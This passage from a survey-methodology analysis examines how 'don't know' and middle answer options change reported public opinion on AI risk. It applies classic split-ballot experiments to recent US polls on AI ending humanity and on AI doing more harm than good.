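A forced-choice question would have given yet another trend. If the same share *q* of unsure respondents had chosen concern in April 2023 and spring 2026, the change would be −1 + 5*q* points, anywhere from a fall of one point to a rise of four. An even split in both waves gives a rise of 1.5. But *q* may have changed. As warnings about AI became more common, the people who were still unsure may have leaned more toward concern than the unsure of 2023 did.

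For 2025, the calculation gives only a range, because YouGov (2025) gave no unsure share for March or June. If that share was between 11 and 18 percent, as in other waves, then between 48 and 52 percent of opinion-holders were worried in June, which may or may not be a majority. The six-point rise in concern from March to June could be anything from three to eleven points among opinion-holders. Pollsters could prevent this uncertainty by printing the unsure share beside every total, or by stating how they treat those answers, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) does.

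### The effect on headlines

Journalists could write several accurate headlines from YouGov's spring 2026 result, and some of them would give opposite impressions:

- "Nearly half of Americans worry that AI will end humanity" (45 percent of all respondents)
- "Most Americans with an opinion worry that AI will end humanity" (about 55 percent of opinion-holders)
- "More Americans are worried about AI ending humanity than are not" (45 percent against 38)
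- "Most Americans do not say they are worried about AI ending humanity" (about 55 percent, counting the unsure with the unconcerned)

In April 2023, a YouGov article described 46 percent as "nearly half." That is accurate, but it lets readers assume the other half is unworried, when 13 percent of the public had taken neither side. The last headline has a worse version of this fault, because "most" depends on counting people who said they didn't know.

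Removing the unsure doesn't change the ratio of concerned to unconcerned people, so it doesn't affect whether more are worried than not. There were about 118 concerned people for every 100 unconcerned, compared with 115 in April 2023 and 91 in November 2023. Removing the unsure does widen the lead, from 7 points to more than 8, but the margin of error grows in the same proportion. Either way, the lead is about as large as its margin of error, so the two groups may really have been equal in size.

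The ratio also doesn't show what would happen if everyone had to answer. If none of the unsure said "concerned", the unconcerned would lead by about ten points, and if all of them did, the concerned would lead by about 25.

News reports often leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. In mid-September 2026, the London polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for the news outlet Politico about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The article describes the 63 percent total as both a majority and "about two-thirds". It does not break down the remaining 37 percent, so readers can't tell how many saw little or no risk and how many didn't know. The total is a majority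 however the unsure are counted, but only if it includes "moderate", because just 37 percent chose one of the two stronger answers.

The same poll asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. About half of respondents thought so, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune. About a quarter chose neither. Excluding them raises the share who think the leaders are sincere to about two-thirds, so either figure could be reported from the same answers.

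## What happens in experiments when "don't know" is added or removed?

Adding a "don't know" option usually draws 5% to 25% of respondents away from the other answers, and more on obscure subjects. Among people who still take a side, the split typically moves by a percentage point or two, often too little to distinguish from chance. Survey researchers have found this in experiments on courts, taxes, welfare, abortion and other subjects. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that offers "not sure" to a random half of respondents on a question about AI and human extinction, so applying these results to AI polls means inferring from other subjects.

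### How many people float

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly divide a sample in half and give each half a different version of the same question. Schuman and Presser ran many of these in the 1970s. They called people "floaters" if they picked a side when "don't know" wasn't offered but chose "don't know" when it was. Each respondent sees only one version, so researchers can't identify individual floaters and instead estimate their number from the difference between the halves' answers.

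*Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports one of these experiments, which the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, ran in 1974 and again in 1982. Interviewers asked half the sample whether local courts "deal too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals". For the other half, they added "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" About 740 people answered each version in each year.

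| Answer | 1974, no option | 1974, option | 1982, no option | 1982, option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harshly, or about right | 15.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| Not harshly enough | 77.9% | 60.3% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| Don't know | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| "Not harshly enough" among opinion-holders | 84% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

Floaters, people who give an opinion only when "don't know" isn't offered, made up 22 percent of the public in 1974 and 11 percent in 1982. Offering "don't know" cut the share of all respondents who wanted harsher courts by 18 points in 1974. Among respondents who gave an opinion, however, the share was almost the same with or without the option in both years.

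The table also shows roughly how floaters answer when "don't know" isn't offered. In 1974, of the 22 points that moved to "don't know", nearly 18 came from "not harshly enough". So without that option, about four in five floaters chose the popular side, much like everyone else. If they had flipped coins, about 71 percent of the half without the option would have said "not harshly enough". The actual figure was 78 percent, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 1982 figures show a similar pattern.

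Schuman and Scott conclude that questions with and without a "don't know" option show about the same change over time, as long as researchers use the same version throughout. This is true among people who gave an opinion, whose demand for harsher courts rose by six points without the option and four with it. But the share of *all* respondents who wanted harsher courts rose by eight points without the option and sixteen with it, because the number of people who felt too ill-informed to say had halved. YouGov's extinction series has the same problem in the opposite direction, because its unsure share has grown.

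Education made less difference than might be expected. Floaters made up about 28 percent of the least educated third of the sample and 24 percent of the most educated third in 1974, and about 14 and 12 percent in 1982. The wording may explain this, since "enough information" is a demanding standard that careful graduates may feel they don't meet. By contrast, twice as many people without a degree as graduates choose YouGov's plain "Not sure" on the extinction question.

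Other experiments give similar totals. According to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), 4.7 percent of people in the 1978 General Social Survey did not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when interviewers didn't mention "don't know", compared with 22.4 percent when they did. In a 1964 study described in *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick, 2002), undergraduates filled in 29 items about the traits of various nationalities and ethnic groups. Nobody abstained when the questionnaire had no explicit option to do so. When it offered "no opinion" and "can't decide", an average of 22 percent abstained, ranging from 5 to 57 percent across items.

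The share of people who choose "don't know" depends heavily on the subject. In the Dutch web experiment, where "don't know" drew an average of 14 to 16 percent, van de Maat found that 39 percent abstained on whether the United Nations has too little power, and 7 percent on differences in income. The question on AI and extinction, on which 18 percent are unsure, is close to the average for such experiments.

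### Why a full filter draws more people than an option

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that in Schuman and Presser's experiments a full filter, the separate question that comes first, typically raised the "don't know" share by 20 to 25 points over the standard form. Other researchers found the same range, except that the rise was much smaller on a very familiar topic and much larger on an unfamiliar one. After Schuman and Presser removed the "don't knows", the split between the sides in most cases did not differ significantly between the two forms.

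An explicit "don't know" option is milder, but it still reduces how many people give opinions on things they know nothing about. Schuman and Presser asked about two pieces of proposed legislation that almost nobody in the public could have heard of. When the questions didn't include a "no opinion" option, 30 percent gave an opinion, compared with 10 percent or fewer when they did.

Besides removing noise, as that result suggests, filters may also discourage people who do have a view from giving it, according to Hippler and Schwarz (1988) in *"No opinion"-filters*. They gave 320 students at the University of Illinois the statement that the Russians were basically trying to get along with America, in one of four versions: with no filter, with an explicit "no opinion" answer, with the filter "Do you have an opinion on this?", or with the stronger filter "Have you thought enough about this issue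 to have an opinion on it?" They then asked the students how many further questions they expected.

| Version | Further questions expected |
|---|---|
| No filter | 1.9 |
| "No opinion" among the answers | 3.2 |
| "Do you have an opinion on this?" | 4.8 |
| "Have you thought enough about this issue...?" | 7.4 |

Students who got the stronger filters also expected harder questions and were less confident that they would know enough to answer them. A smaller study of business students in Mannheim found the same difference between the weak and the strong filter. So people who would be willing to say whether they favour or oppose something may claim to have no opinion because they expect hard questions about it. A strong filter before a question about AI risk, such as "Have you thought enough about whether AI could end humanity to have an opinion?", would probably produce a large unsure share,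 and many of those people would have a general feeling that they were willing to report.

### What guessing and satisficing predict

Converse and Krosnick disagree about what floaters do when a pollster gives them no "don't know", and their accounts lead to different numbers.

The model Converse fitted to his three rounds of interviews divided the public into people whose opinions never changed and people who answered at random each time. If the model is right, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. Smith reports that the model matched the data almost perfectly for one question, on power and housing, and fairly closely for the others. For a question with two sides, the model predicts that floaters, who pick a side only when "don't know" isn't offered, will split evenly, so forcing a choice pulls the result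 toward 50–50.

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) contrasts two explanations for why people choose "don't know". The older one is that they have no opinion to give. The other is satisficing, which means they have an opinion but take a shortcut. If satisficing is the reason, floaters, who choose "don't know" only when it is offered, should divide like everybody else, and the split between the sides should be the same with or without the option.

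Let *h* be the share of opinion-holders who are concerned and *d* the unsure share, as before. If the unsure guess,

forced-choice share = (1 − *d*) × *h* + *d* × 50%

which means that the distance from 50 percent shrinks by the fraction *d*. If they satisfice, the forced-choice share is simply *h*.

The two predictions are far apart when opinion on a question is lopsided. On YouGov's question about AI making crime easier, the predicted share concerned is 78 percent under guessing and 84 percent under satisficing. On extinction, the figures are 54 and 55 percent, and an experiment would need more than 50,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The extinction question is therefore a poor test of whether people are guessing about AI, and the national figure on extinction hardly depends on which theory is right.

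Both theories could be wrong in a way that matters. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that people often form an answer on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For a person with no view about AI and extinction, the question itself brings one to mind, the end of the human race. She might reason that anyone should be concerned about that, or the question might remind her of a film and she might dismiss the risk. In either case, the floaters would lean heavily one way instead of splitting evenly or in proportion to everyone else.

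| What floaters do on the extinction question | Floaters who say "concerned" | Forced-choice share |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 50% | 54% |
| Divide like opinion-holders | 55% | 55% |
| Mostly react to the frightening scenario | 80%, for example | 59% |
| Mostly dismiss it | 20%, for example | 49% |

The 80 and 20 percent figures are hypothetical. A pull as strong as 80 percent would be fairly easy to detect, requiring a little over 2,000 people in each half, the size of an ordinary large poll.

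### The American experiment of 2022

The most careful recent test is by Mads Elkjær of the University of Copenhagen and Christopher Wlezien of the University of Texas. They were concerned that many pollsters leave out "don't know" because of research by Krosnick and his colleagues, which relied on face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, even though most polling has since moved online. One respondent in their survey complained of having to choose a side on the estate tax and asked them to treat the answer as "forced and therefore invalid."

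Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, recruited 4,810 Americans from the online panel Prolific between September and December 2022, matching the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. They asked everyone to answer "support" or "oppose" to eight policy questions, one on each of these subjects: abortion, border security, capital gains tax cuts, the estate tax, infrastructure, the minimum wage, transgender people in the military and vaccine mandates. A random half could also choose "don't know", which was always listed last. The researchers told both halves beforehand that they could skip any question. After each answer they asked how sure the person was, and at the end they tested political knowledge with five factual questions.

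The half of respondents who weren't offered "don't know" left only 10 of 19,240 questions blank, or 0.05 percent. The other half chose "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, or 15 percent. That share was 38.5 percent for the estate tax, 20 percent for capital gains tax, and between about 6 and 13 percent for the rest. AI and extinction, at 18 percent in YouGov's poll, would fall just below capital gains tax and well above the minimum wage.

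Among all respondents, average support for the eight policies was 67.3 percent without a "don't know" option and 58.8 percent with one. On the estate tax, the capital gains tax and the vaccine mandates, one side had a majority only when the option was missing. Most people wanted to repeal the estate tax without the option, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was offered.

With unsure respondents excluded, the effect nearly vanished. Offering "don't know" moved the result away from 50–50, as the guessing theory predicts, but by only 1 point on average, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12). The largest shift, 3 points on vaccine mandates, was the only one of the eight that was statistically significant. Results on infrastructure, the minimum wage and abortion moved 1.5 to 1.9 points in the predicted direction. Border security and transgender service moved by less than a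 point, and the two tax questions moved slightly in the opposite direction.

Satisficing seems to be the better explanation for the average result, but the results differ between people who know a lot about politics and people who know little. Elkjær and Wlezien looked separately at the 18 percent who had answered at most one of the five factual questions correctly.

| Question | Shift away from 50–50 when the option is present, low-knowledge respondents | *p* |
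|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 points | 0.019 |
| Abortion | 7.2 points | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure | 5.6 points | 0.023 |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 points | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points | 0.21 |

When there was no "don't know" option, low-knowledge respondents were split almost exactly in half over whether to keep the estate tax, but when there was one, only 39 percent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Adding the option barely changed the results on any of the five subjects among people who had answered four or five of the factual questions correctly. On infrastructure, the shift fell from 5.6 points in the least knowledgeable group to 2.6 in the middle group and about zero in the most knowledgeable.

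On the other three subjects, capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, low-knowledge respondents did not shift as the guessing theory predicts. Three significant results out of eight is more than chance would normally produce, so the effect is probably real, but it is not universal. The capital gains result is hard to explain, because people were unsure about that question more often than about any other except the estate tax, and so should have guessed often. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that on such questions people may settle for a good-enough answer or use rules of thumb.

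They also estimated that about 37 percent of floaters, the people who would have said "don't know" if they could, answered at random when they couldn't, and that the rest had a preference. The share answering at random was 73 percent among low-knowledge floaters and 4 percent among the best informed. The estimate assumes that floaters who don't guess split between the answers in the same proportions as the opinion-holders. If something pulled floaters toward one answer, that assumption would fail and the estimate would be wrong, with no sign of the error.

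Guessing affects comparisons between groups. On infrastructure and abortion, whether better or less informed people were more supportive depended on the version of the survey. The effect was similar but weaker for groups defined by education, income and gender. In YouGov's extinction poll, the gap in concern between graduates and everyone else widens when unsure respondents are excluded. The 2022 experiment suggests that a forced choice might narrow it again, because people without a degree would be more likely to guess.

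Elkjær and Wlezien's question about confidence gives another way to tell the two theories apart. If floaters are satisficing, they have opinions, so there is no reason to expect them to be less sure of their answers than others. If they are guessing or hold only weak views, the half not offered "don't know" should give less confident answers, and it did. Offering the option raised confidence by 0.2 standard deviations on average, by 0.07 on the minimum wage and by 0.6 on the estate tax.

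However, a pollster who drops "not sure" from an AI question won't identify everyone who would have chosen it by asking people afterward how certain they are. Across the eight questions, 91 percent said they were fairly or extremely sure of their answer. On the estate tax, 79 percent did, although nearly two in five would have chosen "don't know" if they could, so at least some of those people must have said they were sure of an answer they would have avoided giving.

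Van de Maat's Dutch experiment had produced a similar result on the overall balance of opinion ten years earlier. With "don't know" answers removed, the four versions of her questionnaire gave nearly the same distribution of opinions on every question. The majority changed only where opinion was already evenly split. For example, about half agreed that the government should lower welfare benefits to encourage people to work, and agreement reached 51 percent in the forced-choice version. Opinion on the extinction question is close enough to evenly split that its majority could change too.

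Van de Maat also timed the answers, because people who use "don't know" as a shortcut should finish sooner. The group with the most explicit "don't know" option took 196 seconds on average, and the forced-choice group took 181. She reads this as evidence against satisficing, but it is weaker than it looks, because the slower group had an extra sentence to read in the questions and a group average can hide a minority who hurry.

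### When researchers press the floaters for an answer

Split-ballot experiments show only what floaters do in aggregate. Hippler and Schwarz observed them directly by asking them the question anyway. In a 1986 telephone survey of 336 adults in Mannheim, they asked about the effect of horror videos on teenagers, with four answers ranging from "very harmful" to "not at all harmful". This question resembles the AI concern questions more than a choice between supporting and opposing a tax does, because it has graded answers and concerns a possible harm from a new technology.

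Without a filter, 3 percent of respondents volunteered that they didn't know. The interviewer first asked some respondents whether they had an opinion, a weak filter, and 7 percent said no. The interviewer first asked others whether they had thought much about the issue, a strong filter, and 25 percent said no. The interviewer then asked the question of everyone who had said no to a filter, and all of them answered it.

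| How harmful are horror videos to teenagers? | People with no opinion at first | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful | 29% | 56% |
| Harmful | 37% | 34% |
| Somewhat harmful | 31% | 9% |
| Not at all harmful | 3% | 1% |

The floaters judged the videos harmful, but less harmful than the other respondents did. Neither theory fits this result. If the floaters were satisficing, their answers should have divided like everyone else's. The other theory predicts an even spread over the four answers, but only 3 percent of the floaters chose the last one. Ehrlich found something similar among undergraduates in 1964, when the people drawn to "no opinion" were mostly those who would otherwise have given moderate answers.

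This suggests that a forced choice about AI would add more to "somewhat concerned" and "not very concerned" than to "very concerned", and that the unsure would be less worried than everyone else. In Mannheim, 66 percent of the floaters chose one of the two strongest answers, against 90 percent of the others. If the unsure in YouGov's spring 2026 poll were also 24 points below everyone else, 31 percent of them would say "concerned", and the forced-choice share would be about 51 percent instead of 55. This only illustrates the scale, because the Mannheim study had 35 floaters, and German views of horror videos in 1986 are very different from American views of AI.

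Hippler and Schwarz tried to find out what the floaters were basing their answers on. They first suspected that people who hold an unpopular view claim to have none, to avoid having to defend it. In 1987 they asked 165 adults around Heidelberg whether petrol stations should go on selling leaded petrol, and what they thought most other people wanted. Ten percent said they had no opinion, and again all of them answered when pressed. On a seven-point scale, these people placed themselves almost exactly where they placed the majority, near the middle, while those with an opinion placed themselves a full point away from the majority. That looks more like going along with what they take to be the general view than hiding an unpopular one, but the finding rests on only about sixteen floaters.

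If unsure respondents go along with what they think is the majority view, the forced-choice result on AI extinction depends partly on what people believe others think. Someone who has seen headlines saying that most Americans are worried about AI might say she is worried too, and her answer would then count toward the results that later headlines report.

### YouGov's second poll of April 2023

Experiments on AI questions have varied things other than the "don't know" option. The 2018 GovAI survey randomised the arguments people read, which barely changed the share who said they didn't know. In a poll from April 7 to 11, 2023, YouGov randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One version gave no arguments. Another described an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called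 for the pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The third described the letter and also gave the critics' case.

| Version | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% | about 21% |
| The letter's argument | 61% | 19% | about 20% |
| The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | about 20% |

About a fifth of respondents took no side, whichever version they got. There is no sign that an argument in either direction turned unsure people into supporters or opponents, but with about 330 people per version, the test could not have detected a difference of a few points.

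The same poll contains the closest thing to a filter on an AI extinction question. After YouGov's first poll on the subject, critics on social media and in the press objected that the question assumed AI could end the human race. So in this poll YouGov first asked how likely that was, and skipped the question about concern for the 10 percent who answered "impossible". Of all respondents, 46 percent were very concerned (18 percent) or somewhat concerned (28 percent), the same total as in the first poll.

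This partly answers the critics' objection, but it reveals little about people who don't know. The screen removes people who reject the idea, which is itself a firm opinion. People who had never thought about AI and extinction could choose any other answer about its likelihood and still be asked how concerned they were. A full filter would instead have removed people with no opinion and kept those who call the idea absurd.

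The screen also could not have lowered the result by much. People who think AI cannot end humanity would presumably say they aren't concerned about it, so removing them would leave the number of concerned people about the same. In the first poll, 17 percent said they were not at all concerned, and most of the "impossible" group would have been among them.

YouGov also changed several other things between the two polls:

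- The second poll was much smaller, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and covered only adult citizens.
- In the first poll, people had just answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the pause, the latter quoting the letter's warning. In the second, YouGov dropped the question on intelligence and moved the pause to after the extinction questions.
- The second poll began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
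- It then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes, among them nuclear weapons, a pandemic, an asteroid and an alien invasion.

Some of these changes could have lowered concern and others raised it. Without the quoted warning, people had less reason to be alarmed about AI. After several questions on the end of humanity, they may have found the idea easier to take seriously. The matching 46 percent may mean that none of these changes mattered or that their effects cancelled out. The pause question gives a reason for caution, because support fell from 69 percent in the first poll to 61 percent in the second even though both gave the letter's argument in identical words. That drop is too large to be sampling error, so something about the timing or the surrounding questions changed the answers.

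The second poll also provides weak evidence of a one-sided pull, which would undermine both theories. Before YouGov named any cause, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race. When it named nuclear weapons, 66 percent were concerned about those ending the human race, although anyone worried about that should also have been worried about the general case. YouGov's explanation is that mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to say they're concerned. Naming a vivid cause may have an especially strong effect on people who had no view beforehand. For AI, the difference from the general question was only 3 points, within the margin of error.

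YouGov kept the 10 percent in its total. If it had counted only the people who were asked about concern, the share would have been a 51 percent majority, but only because that count leaves out the people most certain that there was nothing to worry about.

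## Do middle options hide people who do not know?

Many people who choose a middle answer on an unfamiliar subject have no opinion about it. In 2008, British interviewers asked people why they had answered "neither" on three such subjects, and between 69 and 84 percent turned out to have no view. This share is probably smaller for AI, because more people have heard of it and because pollsters often word the middle answer as "equally good and bad" instead of "neither". Even so, if a quarter of the people who chose the middle answer in Annenberg's summer 2026 poll had no opinion, the unsure share would be about 17 percent instead of 8.

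### What a middle option does to the two sides

In work published in 1980, Schuman and Presser tested the middle option as well as "don't know". They asked one random half of the sample whether marijuana laws should be more or less strict, and gave the other half the added choice of keeping them "the same as now". The middle option was "the right amount" in a question about foreign aid, and "middle of the road" in one that asked people to place themselves politically between left and right. When a question left out the middle option, interviewers still recorded it if someone volunteered it.

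Considerably more people chose the middle position when it was offered. The extra people came from the two sides in roughly equal proportion, so the ratio between the sides hardly changed. "Don't know" answers fell by about two points on average, which could be chance. *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) reviews these experiments and the ones that followed. A 1990 mail survey gave similar results, but in experiments published in 1980 and 1987, the middle option shifted the balance between the sides slightly, in no consistent direction.

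A middle option can remove a majority even if it leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, with no middle option. Fifty-five percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good. If a middle option had drawn half of each side, about 28 percent would have said more harm and 17 percent more good. The ratio would be the same, but "more harm" would no longer be the majority answer.

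Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a poll that included a middle answer. Fifty-two percent said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39 percent said it does more harm, and 9 percent said it does more good. Among people who took a side, 81 percent chose harm, compared with 62 percent in Quinnipiac's poll, so the ratio between the sides seems to have changed.

Much of that gap probably arises because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, asked about both and offered the same answers each time. Of those who took a side, 71 percent expected a negative effect on society and 57 percent expected a negative effect on themselves. That 14-point difference would account for most of the 19-point gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac.

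### What people mean by "neither"

Split-ballot experiments show how many people move to a middle option when one is offered, but not why. A person might be neutral, have a slight preference they haven't bothered to work out, or have no opinion and find "neither" easier to say than "I don't know". Sturgis and colleagues call this last answer a "hidden don't know".

They looked for it in a face-to-face survey of 3,113 people in mainland Britain in April and May 2008. Each person got one of three questions at random:

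- How satisfied or dissatisfied are you with the performance of the European Commission?
- How important or unimportant is it for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology?
- Do you agree or disagree that the advantages of genetically modified foods outweigh any dangers?

A printed card showed five answers, with "neither" in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the card, but interviewers recorded it when people said it. Interviewers asked anyone who chose "neither" what they had meant. People could reply that they didn't really have an opinion, that they had an opinion "right in the middle", or that neither description fitted. Those who gave the last reply explained their answer in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

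| Subject | Answered "neither" | Of these, had no opinion | Of these, truly neutral | Volunteered "don't know" | No opinion in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | 79% | 18% | 29% | about 52% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 84% | 13% | 30% | about 40% |
| Genetically modified foods | 27% | 69% | 26% | 18% | about 37% |

The final column adds the hidden don't knows to the open ones. For the European Commission, the usual count would show 29 percent with no opinion and 30 percent neutral. After the follow-up, about half had no opinion and only about 5 percent were neutral.

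The follow-up may overstate how many people in the middle have no opinion. "I don't really have an opinion on this issue" was the first reply offered and the easiest to give, so some people with a weak view may have chosen it to avoid explaining themselves. In a 2009 American study, Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas asked people at the midpoint which way they leaned. They found that using these leanings did not make the answers more valid, and concluded that such people "belonged there". Sturgis and colleagues reply that the study tested only whether people in the middle were concealing a preference. It could not tell neutral people from people with no view.

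In Britain, people who hid a "don't know" behind the middle option tended to be more interested in the subject than people who said it openly, the opposite of what satisficing would predict. In the accepted manuscript of *Middle alternatives revisited*, 45 percent of those who hid a "don't know" about the European Commission were fairly or very interested in politics, against 30 percent of those who said it openly. On genetically modified foods, 36 percent were interested in science, against 24 percent. The difference on nanotechnology was smaller and could be chance. In an earlier working paper, Sturgis and colleagues also found that, among people with no opinion, the odds of hiding it were two to three times as high for graduates as for people without qualifications. They conclude that people who feel they *ought* to have an opinion use "neither" to save face.

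AI polls may also get more "don't know" answers when the question offers that option. Quinnipiac's March 2026 question on whether AI development is led by people who represent your interests ended with "or don't you know enough about it to say?", and 46 percent chose that answer. On questions without that phrase, 11 percent gave no opinion on whether businesses are open enough about their use of AI, and 13 percent gave none on whether the government does enough to regulate it. The question about interests is harder, which explains part of the gap, but the wording also lets people admit that they don't know without embarrassment.

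### Does a "don't know" option clear the middle?

If people who don't know say "neither" only because "don't know" is missing from the card, adding it should stop them from doing so. Sturgis and colleagues tested this in October 2008 with 2,084 new respondents. They repeated two of the questions and showed "don't know" on the card to a random half.

| | "Neither", no option | "Neither", option shown | "Don't know", no option | "Don't know", option shown |
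|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 25% | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Genetically modified foods | 28% | 25% | 22% | 22% |

Adding "don't know" to the answer card hardly shrank the middle group. On the question about the European Commission, the extra "don't know" answers came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. Even with "don't know" on the card, around 70 percent or more of those who said "neither" had no opinion when asked.

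*Scale-sensitive response behavior!?* (Wetzelhütter, 2020) found the opposite. In an online survey about the student union at an Austrian university, 1,282 students rated 20 items on a scale from "very satisfied" to "not satisfied at all". Each student was randomly given one of four versions: four answers alone, four answers and a midpoint, four answers and "don't know", or four answers with both. Students who had a midpoint but no "don't know" chose the midpoint for 7.1 of the 20 items on average, while those who had both chose the midpoint for 4.0. Across the three groups of items, the midpoint's share of answers was between 7 and 17 percentage points lower when "don't know" was also available.

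Adding the midpoint to a version that already had "don't know" only slightly reduced the number of items answered "don't know", from 6.4 to 6.1. So students who didn't know chose the midpoint when "don't know" was not offered, but students in the middle did not choose "don't know" when there was no midpoint. The effect was stronger among students who had not voted in student elections, who presumably knew less about the union.

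Two differences between the studies could explain why the results conflict. Wetzelhütter's students answered on a screen, so they had no interviewer to feel embarrassed in front of. Her midpoint also had no words, only a face symbol or a plain button, because she wanted to avoid face-saving answers. The midpoint on the British card was labelled "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", which is true of someone who has never thought about the European Commission. Most AI polls are online, as hers was, but they put words on the middle answer. Her sample is also a poor guide to the general public, because only 7 percent of the students she invited finished the survey.

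Her data also show that a midpoint does not always draw evenly from both sides. Among students who took a side on support from the union, about 69 percent were satisfied when there was no midpoint and about 80 percent when there was one, because the midpoint drew mostly students who were mildly dissatisfied. On one of the other two groups of items, the satisfied share hardly changed.

### How many of Annenberg's 35 percent could be hidden?

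In its summer 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years will be positive or negative. Thirty-nine percent said negative, 18 percent positive and 35 percent equally positive and negative, while 8 percent were not sure. If a fraction *f* of the 35 percent have no opinion, the unsure share is 8 + 35*f* percent.

The table is an illustration. Annenberg's published questions don't include a follow-up that would measure *f*, so the last two rows use the lowest and highest figures from Britain.

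| Fraction of middle answers that are hidden don't knows | Unsure share | Expect a negative impact, among opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 42% |
| One in ten | about 12% | 44% |
| A quarter | about 17% | 47% |
| Half | about 26% | 52% |
| 69% | about 32% | 57% |
| 84% | about 37% | 62% |

If at least 40 percent of the middle answers came from people who did not know, a majority of those with an opinion would expect a negative impact. There would still be a little over two pessimists for every optimist.

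The British figures are probably too high for this question. Sturgis and colleagues chose subjects that few people had thought about, and they expect fewer hidden don't knows on better-known ones. Three-quarters of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. The wording also matters, because a person with no view can truthfully say she considers AI *neither* positive nor negative, but would have to make up a view to call it "equally positive and negative".

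Annenberg's results by subject also suggest that *f* is not very large. If people without an opinion often chose "equally", that answer should be more common on subjects where more people are unsure. But across all thirteen areas Annenberg asked about, the correlation between the middle share and the unsure share is about 0.1. For example, the middle share was 23 percent for jobs, where few people were unsure, and 22 percent for competition with China, where many were. People who didn't know may have chosen "Not sure" instead, as Wetzelhütter's students did.

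The results by AI use are harder to interpret. Heavy users were less likely to be unsure than people who don't use AI, and more likely to choose the middle answer (37 percent to 22). They may have seen AI do some things well and others badly, in which case "equally" is an informed answer. But face-saving would produce the same pattern, since people who use AI every day may feel they should have a view on it.

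Pew's February 2026 question on society is close to Annenberg's but covers 20 years instead of ten. In Pew's poll, 40 percent of respondents answered negative, 16 percent positive, 31 percent equally positive and negative, and 13 percent not sure. The last two answers total 44 percent in Pew's poll and 43 percent in Annenberg's, although the split between them differs. Small details of the survey may move some people between "equally" and "not sure", so the combined share seems more reliable than either part.

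The AI question most similar to the British ones is from 2018. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, 28 percent of Americans said they neither supported nor opposed the development of AI, and another 10 percent didn't know. If the British fractions applied, between 29 and 33 percent in total had no opinion. Neutral answers about a pause on AI development may also include people with no opinion.

### Two polls on harm and good in 2023

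The share of people choosing a middle option differed widely between two polls taken three months apart in 2023. Monmouth University (2023) found that 46 percent of Americans expected AI to do about equal amounts of harm and good to society, while the research organisation Rethink Priorities found 19 percent. Very few people in either poll gave no opinion.

| | Monmouth University | Rethink Priorities |
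|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 9% | 48% |
| More harm than good | 41% | 31% |
| Equal or even | 46% | 19% |
| Don't know or no opinion | 3% | 2% |
| Date | January 26 to 30, 2023 | April 21, 2023 |
| Sample | 805 adults by telephone | 2,444 adults on the online panel Prolific |
| Answers | One grade of good, one of harm, and equal | Several grades of good and harm, and an even answer |

The wording also differed. Monmouth first explained that people sometimes refer to AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". It then asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop" such computers, as if AI did not yet exist. Rethink Priorities thinks this description may have led people to imagine hostile or frightening machines. Rethink Priorities' own results also depend on a statistical model, which adjusts its sample of Prolific members, who volunteer for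 online surveys, to match the population.

Rethink Priorities suspected that its extra answer options, such as "much more good", might have pushed people toward the even answer, but the share who chose that answer was less than half of Monmouth's. The extra options may instead have drawn people away from it. In Monmouth's poll, someone who expected a little more good than harm had to choose between "more good than harm" and "about equal". In the Rethink Priorities poll, "more good" was a moderate answer because people could also choose "much more good".

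The smaller middle in the Rethink Priorities poll can't account for the whole difference. It was 27 points smaller, and if all 27 points had gone to "more good", that answer would have risen from 9 to 36 percent, but it reached 48. At least part of the gap must come from the sample, the timing or the description of AI, so comparing these two polls can't isolate the effect of the middle option.

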